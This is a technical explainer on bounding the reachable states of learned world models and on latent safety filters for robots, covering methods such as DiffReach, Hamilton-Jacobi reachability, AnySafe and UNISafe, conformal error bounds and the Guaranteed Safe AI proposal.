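Early in training, the sets can be so large that the penalty makes training unstable. Training therefore starts with one-step predictions and gradually moves to longer ones, while the starting box shrinks to its intended size.

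The Gramian penalty of Sharma and colleagues rewards a model in which actions move the state a long way, whereas the penalty here acts on how far an initial uncertainty spreads while the actions stay the same. It can still distort the model. Suppose the true system is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t), the logged states have unit variance, and the starting box has a width of 0.1. A model x(t+1) = ax(t), trained for one step with λ = 1, minimises (a - 1.2)² + ln(1 + 0.1a), which gives a ≈ 1.155. After ten steps the model's set is 0.42 wide and the true set is 0.62 wide. The bound is then correct for the model but leaves out about a third of the states the true system can reach.

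Shen and Chou compared their sets with the true dynamics on two simulated tasks, pushing a T-shaped object and flying a quadrotor. They sampled 64 states from each of 1,000 starting boxes, followed them through the true dynamics, and measured the volume they covered. Models with certified training produced sets much closer to these volumes than ordinary models did, but their prediction or tracking was slightly less accurate. A set with the right volume can still be in the wrong place. Their plots show that states drawn from the sets overlap closely with real trajectories, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a count of how many trajectories stayed inside the sets.

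### Planning with the sets, and how tight they are

In MPC, the planner computes a reachable set for each action sequence it samples and adds a penalty if a set touches an obstacle or grows too large. It then refines the best sequence by gradient descent. Planning with reachable sets and certified models succeeded more often than ordinary MPC with ordinary models when disturbances were large, especially for the quadrotor, but made little difference when they were small. In one failure of ordinary MPC, the planner placed the pusher so close to the object that an unintended contact knocked it permanently off course. On a real robot arm, the new planner ran about ten times per second, or five with refinement, although Shen and Chou describe this trial as qualitative.

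For a randomly initialised network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons, DiffReach computed ten-step reachable sets about 100 times as fast as CROWN applied to all the steps jointly, but its sets were slightly looser. In one test, splitting a starting box into eight parts and bounding each separately cut the total volume from 91.9 to 27.6 and increased the time from 2 to 5 milliseconds.

The largest test was a swarm of six quadrotors coupled by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables. Over 100 steps, the computed set was on average 1.37 times as wide in the position coordinates as the set covered by 100,000 sampled runs. Because sampling misses extreme cases, the computed set is at most that much wider than the true reachable set. The bound was looser for a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. The computed set for the position of the arm's tip was 1.75 and 1.96 times as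 wide as the sampled one in the two directions. Splitting into 512 parts reduced these ratios to 1.53 and 1.44.

The method performed worst over long horizons in continuous time. The table gives the median ratio of computed to sampled volume for the quadrotor as the horizon grows to five times its original length.

| Bound | Original horizon | 3 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model, discrete steps | 1.32 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
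| Neural controller, continuous time | 1.86 | 3.83 | 18.62 |
| The same, split into 8 parts | 1.92 | 3.83 | 6.24 |

These medians leave out runs whose computed set became infinite. In continuous time, this happened in 42% of the long runs before splitting and 24% after.

The size of the swarm is weak evidence of how large a world model DiffReach could handle, because Shen and Chou do not describe the swarm's dynamics as learned. Their learned planning model for the pushing task has five state variables and roughly 20,000 parameters, and the one for the quadrotor has three state variables. CF-JEPA's latent state is almost 40 times as long as the pushing model's state, and LeWorldModel's predictor has about 500 times as many parameters as the pushing model.

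### One plan or every allowed action

The sets in DiffReach's planner describe where the system can end up if the agent carries out one particular plan from a slightly uncertain starting state. The reachable set defined in the first section covers every allowed sequence of actions. For the cart that starts at rest at the origin, the plan "no input, twice" leads only to the origin. A certificate for that plan does not rule out a derailment under another plan.

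To bound the set for all actions, the algorithm can treat each action as a further unknown. If u(t) may take any value between -1 and 1, it joins the entries of z. After two steps the cart's state is then

x = (1, 1) u(0) + (0, 1) u(1)

and letting both inputs range over [-1, 1] gives exactly the parallelogram from the first section. If the algorithm instead draws a box after each step, it gets positions from -1 to 1 and velocities from -2 to 2. This box has twice the area of the parallelogram and includes the unreachable state (-1, 2).

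Keeping every action as a separate unknown takes a lot of memory, since the swarm's 18 inputs over 100 steps would give 1,800 unknowns. The algorithm can save memory by moving old actions into the interval r, but it then loses track of how the state depends on them. The true set of reachable states is also much larger than for a single plan, so more neurons have inputs that can change sign, and the linear bounds become looser. A favourable ratio for fixed actions, such as 1.37, therefore doesn't carry over to the set for all actions.

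The reachable set a developer needs depends on the claim. The set for a single plan is enough to approve that plan before a robot carries it out. Showing that no planner, user or retrained policy can bring about a harmful state requires the set over all allowed actions. Bounds for a fixed neural controller fall between these two, because they cover every situation in which that controller might act but do not cover other controllers. Under MPC, a certificate for one plan does not guarantee that a safe plan will exist when the agent replans. Safety filters address this by keeping the agent away from states where failure is unavoidable.

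### What no algorithm can decide

Every bound so far covers a fixed number of steps. Schilling and Zimmermann's *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* proves that without such a limit, no algorithm can always decide whether a system with a neural controller will ever enter a given set of target states. The proof uses two-counter machines, which are minimal computers with a line number and two counters. Each instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another line if the counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every program on such a machine whether it ever stops. The proof stores the line number and the two counters in a state with three entries, and constructs a ReLU network with six hidden layers that turns each state into the state after the next instruction. The program stops if and only if the state reaches the program's last line, so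 an algorithm that decided reachability would also decide which programs stop.

The controlled system in this proof only copies the network's output into the state, so the theorem also applies to a world model's rollout, in which the latent dynamics repeatedly take their own output as input. Confining the state to a bounded region does not make the problem decidable if the arithmetic is exact. Schilling and Zimmermann recount that Siegelmann and Sontag had already proved undecidability for networks whose neurons cannot output more than 1.

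The problem becomes decidable for ReLU networks when the number of steps is fixed. Such a network maps a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, to a finite union of polyhedra, so a computer could in principle compute the reachable set exactly. But the number of polyhedra can grow exponentially with the number of layers and steps. Even for a single pass through a network, deciding whether some input from one polyhedron produces an output in another is NP-complete. Over-approximating the reachable set avoids this computation but gives up exactness.

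One can also check whether the target is reachable in one step, then two, then three, without a limit. This search ends if the target is reachable but may run forever if it isn't, and a safety proof has to show that the target is unreachable. For a particular network, a finite calculation can still be enough. In the ReLU example, the set after two steps is the point 1, which lies inside the starting interval. The first two steps therefore already cover every later state, so the state stays between -1 and 1.5 forever. Interval arithmetic can't show this because its sets keep growing.

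### From the model to the world

A perfect bound on the model's reachable set is still a bound on the model. To extend it to the real system, we need to know how far the model's prediction can be from the true next state. Suppose this one-step error is at most eps for every real state and action that occurs. Suppose also that the model's Lipschitz constant is L, which means that two states at distance d have predicted successors at most Ld apart. If a rollout is already off by d(t), the next step multiplies this error by at most L and adds at most eps:

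d(t+1) ≤ L d(t) + eps

Starting from zero, the error after H steps is therefore at most

eps (L^H - 1) / (L - 1)

or H × eps if L is exactly 1. Enlarging the model's reachable set by this radius in every direction gives a set that contains every state the real system can reach. For eps = 0.01, the radius is:

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
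| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 455 |

If each latent coordinate has unit variance, a margin of 11.6 in every coordinate covers practically all the training data, so the bound no longer excludes anything of interest. Halving eps halves the radius, but at L = 1.1 the radius grows back to its previous value only about seven steps later.

The formula assumes that errors always grow at the fastest possible rate. It is often better to add a fresh interval of size eps at every step and push the enlarged set through the network. In the ReLU example L is 1, so the formula gives a radius of 0.1 after ten steps. But the function is flat around 1, so each step erases the earlier errors, and the step-by-step calculation keeps the radius at 0.01.

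The remaining step is to find eps, which has to be the maximum error. Training reports an average error, which can be tiny even when the model is badly wrong in the rare moments when a gripper touches an object. Shen and Chou count contact-rich dynamics among the unsolved difficulties of their method. For a world model with an encoder, eps also measures only the distance between latent states. If the encoder discards a quantity, such as the growing one in the example from Toso and colleagues, the latent bound can be valid without limiting that quantity.

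### Estimating the error from held-out data

Shen and Chou state that their guarantees hold for the learned dynamics, and suggest adding an error bound from conformal prediction, a statistical method that requires no assumptions about the network. An engineer collects n trajectories that were not used in training and records the largest one-step error in each. The engineer then chooses an acceptable failure rate α, sorts the n errors from smallest to largest, and sets eps to the error at position (n + 1)(1 - α), rounded up. With 99 trajectories and α = 0.05, eps is the 95th smallest error.

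If the next trajectory comes from the same source as the first 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls within the lowest 95 with a probability of at least 95%. The method uses one number per trajectory because the steps within a trajectory depend on each other, and a 5% failure rate per step would leave little certainty over 50 steps. A failure rate of α = 0.001 requires at least 999 trajectories, and a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

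The argument requires exchangeability, which means that all orders of the old and new trajectories are equally likely. Changing the policy breaks this assumption. In the scalar example from the section on data, the true pair (a, b) was (1, 1), but least squares returned (0.4, -0.2), which fits every trajectory of the logging controller exactly. Conformal calibration therefore gives eps = 0 however many of these trajectories the engineer collects. If a planner then chooses u = 0 at x = 8, the model predicts 3.2, but the true next state is 8. Over all inputs from -4 to 4, the model's one-step reachable set from x = 8 is 2.4 to 4 and the true one is 4 to 12, so the calibrated bound contains only one point of the true set.

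The new policy is usually the planner that the bound was meant to make safe. The engineer could collect new trajectories with that planner, but would have to run it before having a valid bound. The engineer could instead give more weight to old trajectories that resemble the new policy's behaviour, but this works only if the log contains every kind of action the new policy takes. Neither method can give a bound over all allowed actions, because conformal calibration applies to one distribution of trajectories and such a bound has to hold for every distribution that those actions can produce.

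### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests can't provide enough assurance for critical uses of advanced AI, since testers may miss a serious failure. They propose safety guarantees that hold relative to a world model, which engineers may learn from data or write by hand. Each guarantee also needs a safety specification, which states which effects of the AI system are acceptable, and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The world model should cover all relevant future effects and, where feasible, over-approximate them.

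Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to check. A reachable set that provably avoids all unsafe states would be at level 9. World models range from level 0 to level 5, and a trained black-box simulator is at level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4, the model is a proven abstraction of the laws of physics. Most of the world models described so far would be at level 1, so even with a perfect verifier, the guarantee would depend on a weak model.

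The proposal allows for errors in the model. In a simple example, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step. A policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model then meets it in the world with probability at least (1 - p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, this bound is 90% for 10 steps and 61% for 50. For the bound to be 99% over 50 steps, p has to be about 0.0002. This p also has to hold in situations that the AI system itself brings about. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations, and that drivers who get used to autonomous cars may become more aggressive around them. They raise this as an objection to safety claims based on tests, but it applies equally to a value of p estimated from data.

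Because no model predicts people well, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for a person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This treats the person as an additional unknown input, and it would solve the problem of the person beside the robot in the discussion of CF-JEPA. But if a person might walk at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, they could be anywhere within 6 metres after three seconds, and a robot in an ordinary room could prove very few paths safe.

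One objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But a guarantee is harder to achieve than a plan is to carry out, because it needs bounds that hold for everything the system might do, while an agent carrying out a plan needs accurate predictions only along that plan and can correct itself on the way. They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit, which is harder to dispute.

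Nora Ammann, one of the 17, responds to further critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, speaking only for herself. One of them, Andrew Dickson, had objected that proofs about a model are not proofs about the world. Ammann agrees, but says that a model can be right without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. This is the logic of over-approximation, and it is sound, but such a bound is hard to establish for a learned model. Ammann acknowledges that her own example of a useful abstraction, a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation fitted to data, has no certified error bound.

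She therefore adds a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup controller when they disagree. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible, and argues that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Monitoring still has a purpose, because the guarantee holds only if the error bound does. A monitor can check the bound during operation, but it detects a violation only after it has happened, so the backup controller must still be able to recover at that point.

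Dickson also argued that trustworthy guarantees would cover only short periods. Ammann considers this an open question but does not think it would be very damaging. In one design she describes, the verifier only has to show that the backup controller can still recover the system over at least the next two steps. The error radius is still small after two steps, at 0.021 for L = 1.1 and eps = 0.01. However, the backup controller's ability to recover the system needs its own proof. Ammann also limits the proposal to domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and does not consider it promising for chatbots.

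Later assessments are consistent with these limits. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents. It finds that runtime monitoring is the only approach already used in production, and that its guarantees cover only one step or a short horizon. No approach it reviews has all five of the following properties: soundness, completeness, scalability, faithfulness to the meaning of the task, and compatibility with useful performance.

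The largest practical test was to come from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds a programme that Dalrymple started. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI can be economically valuable in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, its current thesis. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped selecting a team to develop the machine-learning capabilities for this because it now expected many of them to arrive without its help. In 2026, ARIA announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the programme's applications work would shift its primary focus from physical systems to cybersecurity. The modelling problem is smaller there because a program's code and the definition of its programming language determine what the program does, as long as the hardware works correctly.

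## Keeping an agent away from states that lead to failure

The bounds so far are calculated forward from a starting state. To protect an agent while it works, an engineer can instead calculate backward from the failures to find every state from which failure is unavoidable. A safety filter has to act before the agent reaches any of these states, even though some look harmless. For example, if a robot arm yanks an open bag of sweets upward by its closed end, there is a moment when nothing has spilled yet but the sweets will fall out whatever the arm does next.

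Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the standard theory for this calculation. It starts from a failure set, the states in which the accident has already happened, and computes the unsafe set, which also includes every state from which the accident is unavoidable.

### The safety Bellman equation

Let l(z) be a margin that is negative in the failure set and positive outside it. A trajectory is only as safe as its worst moment, so its score is the smallest value of l along the way. The safety value V(z) is the best score that any choice of actions can achieve from z:

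V(z) = max over action sequences of ( min over t ≥ 0 of l(z(t)) ), with z(0) = z

The smallest margin along a trajectory is either the margin now or the smallest margin later. The agent's next action can't change the margin now, but it determines the next state f(z, a), and the best score from there is V(f(z, a)). Therefore

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }

This is the safety Bellman equation. If V is negative at a state, the agent cannot avoid failure from there. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a later gain can make up for an earlier loss, but V is a minimum over time, so later gains cannot offset a failure.

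Take a corridor of five cells with a pit in cell 1. At each step the agent can move one cell away from the pit, stay put, or move one cell towards it. A drift then carries it towards the pit, by two cells if it started the step in cell 2 or 3 and by one cell if it started in cell 4 or 5. The agent can't climb out of the pit. Let l be -1 in the pit and the distance to the pit elsewhere. To find V, we start with V = l and apply the equation to every cell until nothing changes:

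| | Cell 1 (pit) | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best next cell | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| V at the start (= l) | -1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| V after one update | -1 | -1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| V after two updates | -1 | -1 | -1 | 3 | 4 |

A third update changes nothing. An agent in cell 2 or 3 can no longer avoid the pit, although from cell 3 it is still two steps away. In cell 4, the only safe action is to move away from the pit. In cell 5, the agent can also safely choose not to move, which takes it to cell 4, but moving towards the pit would take it to cell 3.

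The starting point matters, because setting V to -1 in every cell also satisfies the equation. Methods based on reinforcement learning avoid this ambiguity with a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(z) = (1 - γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }

This version has only one solution, but it gives less weight to distant failures. Cell 3 has a value of -0.52 with γ = 0.9 and still counts as lost, but with γ = 0.7 its value is 0.32, so it looks safe.

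With the exact V, a system that starts outside the unsafe set and follows the safe policy is guaranteed never to reach failure (*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, 2026). The classical theory also covers disturbances. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes it as a zero-sum game between the controller and the worst possible disturbance. If a gust could push the agent one extra cell towards the pit at any step, every cell in the corridor would be in the unsafe set.

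### Latent safety filters

Classical applications need equations for the motion and a formula for the failure, such as a minimum distance to an obstacle. Nobody has a convenient formula for sweets spilling out of a bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore solve the safety Bellman equation inside a world model:

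1. They train a world model on recorded frames and actions, including some recordings of failures.
2. They label frames as safe or failed and train a small network, the failure classifier, to compute l from the latent state.
3. They learn V by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from an encoded real frame and is kept short (25 steps in the simplest task), so that it does not drift far from the data. For continuous actions, a further network learns a safety policy, which picks the action with the highest V.
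4. At run time, the filter uses the world model to predict the result of the proposed action one step ahead. If V exceeds a threshold ε there, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it carries out the safety policy's action.

In theory ε can be zero, but a positive value leaves room for errors. The filter needs only the proposed action, so it can work with a trained policy or a human operator. However, its interventions are abrupt. Some newer filters instead adjust the task policy's actions gradually, according to *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026).

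Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that moves at a constant speed and must steer around a round obstacle. The car's true state is only three numbers, so they could compute V almost exactly on a grid for comparison. The filter worked from images and the car's heading, with a world model trained on 2,000 drives with random steering. The sign of its V was correct for 97.6% of states, against 98.0% for a version that learned from the true state and equations. They then started the car in 250 states from which the grid solution can avoid a collision. The latent safety policy avoided a collision from 240 of them, and the version with the true state did so from 246.

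In the second simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. The task policy was trained with a penalty for toppling. The comparison method, SQRL, uses the same world model and failure classifier, but it estimates the discounted risk of a future failure and overrides actions whose estimated risk exceeds a chosen threshold. Each row covers 50 runs.

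| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter toppled blocks in 10 runs and the stricter SQRL in 11, so the filter's advantage is mainly that the robot still finishes the task. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The failure classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

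In a hardware test, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model was trained on 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 a careful pick-up and 150 a spill. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad task policy on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. The filter reduced the number of runs in which this policy spilled from 11 of 15 to 4 of 15, and three of those 4 runs lost only one sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with it.

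The filter also prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and on a table with a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the image encoder recognises the M&M's bags as bags of sweets, but the latent dynamics still predict the motion of a Skittles bag.

### What the approximation gives up

The grid method that solved the car problem can't work in these latent spaces because they have too many coordinates. A grid with 100 points per coordinate has a million points for the car's three coordinates. The latent state in the first simulations has 544 coordinates, and even two points for each would give about 10¹⁶⁴ points. The robot arm's latent state has 98,304. *CrossSafe* (2026), a project on latent filters that work across different robots, describes reinforcement learning as a way around this growth in grid size, known as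 the curse of dimensionality. Engineers sometimes learn V for much smaller systems too. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) does so for a vehicle model with specified dynamics and eight state variables, and tests the filter on a full-size car near its handling limit.

The guarantee no longer holds when V is learned. Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfect solution would give assurance only relative to the training data for the world model and the classifier, and that errors in the world model, the classifier and V can combine. In the car example, even with ample data and a three-number state, the filter allowed collisions from 10 of the 250 starts where the exact method could prevent them.

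The filter also loses its protection against the worst case when the world model has random transitions, because the latent equation averages V over the possible next states. An action that leads to the pit one time in ten, and otherwise to a cell where V is 3, has an average value of 2.6 and passes the filter, although its worst-case value is -1. Nakamura and colleagues mention that one could use the worst of several samples instead of the average.

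The encoder also loses information. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe state can have the same latent state. When they do, the filter has to treat them alike, so it either blocks a harmless action or allows a dangerous one. Better reinforcement learning can't fix this, because V never receives the missing information.

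Even an approximate V could be used to prove that an agent can stay safe in the model. Suppose that wherever V is at least zero, l is also at least zero and some action leads to a next state where V is again at least zero. Then an agent that starts in such a state can stay safe in the model forever, even if V is far from optimal. In the corridor, a V that is positive only in cell 5 meets this condition, although it needlessly rules out cell 4. Proving the condition for every latent state is difficult. It would require network bounds like those Shen and Chou compute, and the learned planning models in their tests were far smaller than the models behind the latent filters described here. These filters come without such a proof.

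### Constraints chosen at run time

Training determines which states the failure classifier labels as failures. If a table-sweeping robot must keep crumbs out of one area today but gather them there tomorrow, a filter with a fixed classifier would need retraining in between.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with an image of the unwanted outcome. The filter encodes the image as a latent state z_c and treats latent states similar to z_c as failures. The value function, V(z; z_c), takes z_c as an additional input, and during training z_c comes from random frames in the world model's data. Similarity in the raw latent space does not reliably indicate danger, so a projector network learns from labelled positions which latent states should count as similar. Conformal calibration then sets the similarity threshold using pairs of images that a user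 regards as the same failure.

On the simulated car, the AnySafe filter kept the car safe from 92.4% of the starts where safety was possible. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle achieved 90.8%, but was tested only on that obstacle. Without the projector, AnySafe's rate fell to 83.6%, and it misclassified 48% of the states where safety was impossible as safe, compared with 8% with the projector. Users can also change the size of the forbidden region without retraining. When the calibration data defined failure as coming within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. The safety policy still failed on 8 to 12% of the starts, even though each average was above its threshold.

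In a test with a real robot arm sweeping small objects, Agrawal and colleagues chose a forbidden region between two others. AnySafe's V detected the danger there, while three fixed filters trained for other regions did not. But the constraint picture has to resemble frames from the world model's training data. The calibration also guarantees, with a chosen probability, only that the similarity measure recognises a failure. The filter applies the same threshold to V, which would be correct if the reinforcement learning had solved the equation perfectly. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the errors from this learning are small.

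Words are a more flexible way than images to specify what a robot should avoid. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train one filter that takes instructions such as "avoid the milk box". Its latent state comes from π0.5, a robot-control model that processes the camera views, joint readings and instruction together. The value function learns from rollouts in a simulator instead of rollouts generated by a world model. The two tasks are placing a block and wiping a table, each while avoiding one or two named objects. The results table covers 50 scenes per task and includes versions that receive the true object positions for comparison.

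| Filter | Placing: hit a named object | Placing: block placed | Wiping: hit a named object | Wiping: dirt removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 100% | 84% | 62% |
| One filter for all instructions, images | 46% | 40% | 72% | 6% |
| One filter for all instructions, true positions | 46% | 60% | 48% | 9% |
| One filter per object, true positions | 48% | 62% | 18% | 15% |

In the placing task, using the true positions did not lower the collision rate, so poor vision can't be the main cause of the remaining collisions. In the wiping task, poor vision and sharing one filter both seem to matter, and the image-based filter also prevented nearly all the work while removing only a small part of the danger.

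The filter responds to the instruction. In a separate test of the placing task, it let the robot touch an unnamed object in 74% of runs and a named one in 26%. When the objects were not in the filter's training data, the robot touched the named one in 52% of runs. The filter did better in a task where the instruction named the block to grasp next and the unfiltered controller always grasped the wrong one. With three blocks, it got the order right in 80% of runs, and in 82% with new colours. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter doesn't guarantee compliance.

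Training a filter for arbitrary instructions also requires someone or something to decide what counts as a failure. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on this task, using 250 images that showed failures and 250 that didn't. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy but recognised only 56.4% of the failures. The researchers therefore computed l from distances in the simulator, which requires a formula for each type of constraint.

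### Imagination outside the training data

A world model's predictions can make a lost state look safe. Suppose the training data for the corridor contain no step into the pit, and the model wrongly predicts that the agent moves from cell 2 to cell 5. Then V(2) = min{1, 4} = 1 and V(3) = 1, so the filter finds no danger outside the pit. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows the same effect with a simulated car. When the imagined car entered a forbidden area missing from the training data, it jumped to a safe place in the next frame. The resulting latent state looked normal, so the prediction itself gave no sign of the error.

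The UNISafe filter checks the step that produced the prediction. It uses five or ten additional networks trained to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks learn from the same data but start from different random weights, so they tend to disagree more where data are scarce. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution, and the uncertainty u is the entropy of the pooled distribution minus the average entropy of the individual ones. If all the networks predict the same distribution, however broad, u is zero, so it measures missing knowledge rather than noise in the system.

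UNISafe counts a step with u above a threshold as a failure. The new margin is

min{ l(z), κ(threshold - u) }

where κ is a positive constant. The filter then learns V with this margin, so it also avoids states from which the agent could no longer escape into familiar territory. In the corridor, the imagined jump from cell 2 now counts as a failure, and cells 2 and 3 are lost again. If even the safety policy's action leads to an uncertain prediction, the robot can stop and call for help.

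In one test, Seo and colleagues trained the car's world model on 1,000 expert drives that never entered the unsafe set and 50 random drives. The ordinary latent filter misclassified 30% of the lost states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starts, with the car heading for the obstacle, the ordinary filter kept the car safe in 63% of cases and UNISafe in 82%. With 500 or more random drives, both filters classified states equally well, so the uncertainty term mainly makes up for missing data.

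In a simulated task with 1,000 starting positions, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The stack collapsed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the ordinary latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe overrode 38% of the actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter, and left the task unfinished in 8% of runs, compared with 1%. On a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded movements that had toppled a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter and 8% with UNISafe.

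UNISafe uses conformal calibration to set its threshold for flagging unfamiliar steps, but this guarantees only a limit on false alarms. In the stack task, for example, at least 95% of trajectories from the same source as the calibration data should have no more than about 5% of their steps flagged as unfamiliar. The guarantee doesn't limit how many unfamiliar steps the detector misses, and a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Seo and colleagues claim statistical assurance only for this component, not for the whole filter.

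### Predictions that are confidently wrong

Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's uncertainty hardly changed in the zone, and the car crashed. The car also crashed with ACoFi, the method of *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, which raises its safety threshold when successive estimates of V are inconsistent. A value function learned from wrong dynamics can be perfectly consistent with those dynamics, and ACoFi's signal stayed at zero for several steps in the zone.

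Cao and Bansal's filter measures the error directly. After each step, it computes the distance between the predicted latent state and the one that the encoder infers from the new frame. It uses the distances so far to set a radius that past errors exceeded only in a chosen share of steps. Adaptive conformal inference widens the radius after each error that exceeds it and narrows it while predictions are good. The filter then searches the ball of this radius around the next predicted latent state for the lowest V, and intervenes if that value is below the threshold. A cap on the radius keeps the search from going too far into latent states that match no real situation. In the slippery zone, the error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away in time.

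In the hardware test, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws under three conditions with four filters, for a total of 480 runs. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter both prevented many failures, while ACoFi and the ordinary latent filter mostly did not. In another condition, the world model received camera frames that were ten steps old, or about two thirds of a second, and the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. The new filter's search takes about 40 milliseconds per step instead of 17 or 18, which is still fast enough for the robot's 15 steps per second.

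Cao and Bansal compared filters, including UNISafe and their own, in a simulated task in which an arm carries a globe past a vase. When they disturbed the model's timing or delayed its observations, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it classified so many states as unfamiliar. Their own filter completed the task most often. Which filter is better depends on how much worse a broken vase is than an unfinished task.

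Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but it is much weaker than a safety guarantee. With their hardware settings, the error can exceed the radius in at most 45% plus 17/T of the steps, where T is the number of steps. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, this allows 56%, and the bound holds with a probability of at least 75%. It also assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration data, which may no longer be true once the filter starts to intervene. Even a much tighter bound would not rule out an accident, because the error could still exceed the radius at a critical step.

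Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and say that it provides no formal safety guarantee. For example, suppose the drift in cell 4 of the corridor is really two cells, but the model has it as one and is right everywhere else. An agent that has spent a long time in cell 5 has observed no errors, so the radius has shrunk to zero and the filter allows the agent to drift into cell 4. The model predicts that the agent can hold its position there by moving away from the pit. The agent is already in cell 3 when the filter observes its first error.

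## Why planners choose states the model gets wrong

A safety filter checks one proposed action at a time. A planner compares hundreds of action sequences and carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost, so it tends to pick sequences whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose it has two plans to choose from:

| Plan | True cost | Predicted cost | Predicted minus true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
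| B | 3.0 | 0.9 | -2.1 |

The planner takes plan B and loses 2.0 compared with plan A.

Comparing more plans can make this worse. Suppose that all plans have the same true cost and the model's errors are independent and Gaussian. The plan with the lowest predicted cost has an average error of about -1.5 standard deviations if the planner compares 10 plans, and about -2.9 if it compares 300. A real model's errors are not independent, but the planner still selects for underestimates.

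### A bound on the planner's loss

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* proves a limit on this loss, known as the regret. The cost of a plan u is the distance between the goal's latent state and the latent state in which the plan ends. D(u) is the cost in the real system and D̂(u) the cost in the model. Let û be the plan that the planner chooses, u* the plan with the lowest true cost, and g the largest gap between D̂(u) and D(u) over all the plans that the planner considers. Then

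D(û) - D(u*) ≤ 2g

The proof has three steps:

1. The true cost of the chosen plan exceeds its predicted cost by at most g, so D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g.
2. The planner chose û because no other plan has a lower predicted cost, so D̂(û) ≤ D̂(u*).
3. The predicted cost of the best plan exceeds its true cost by at most g, so D̂(u*) ≤ D(u*) + g.

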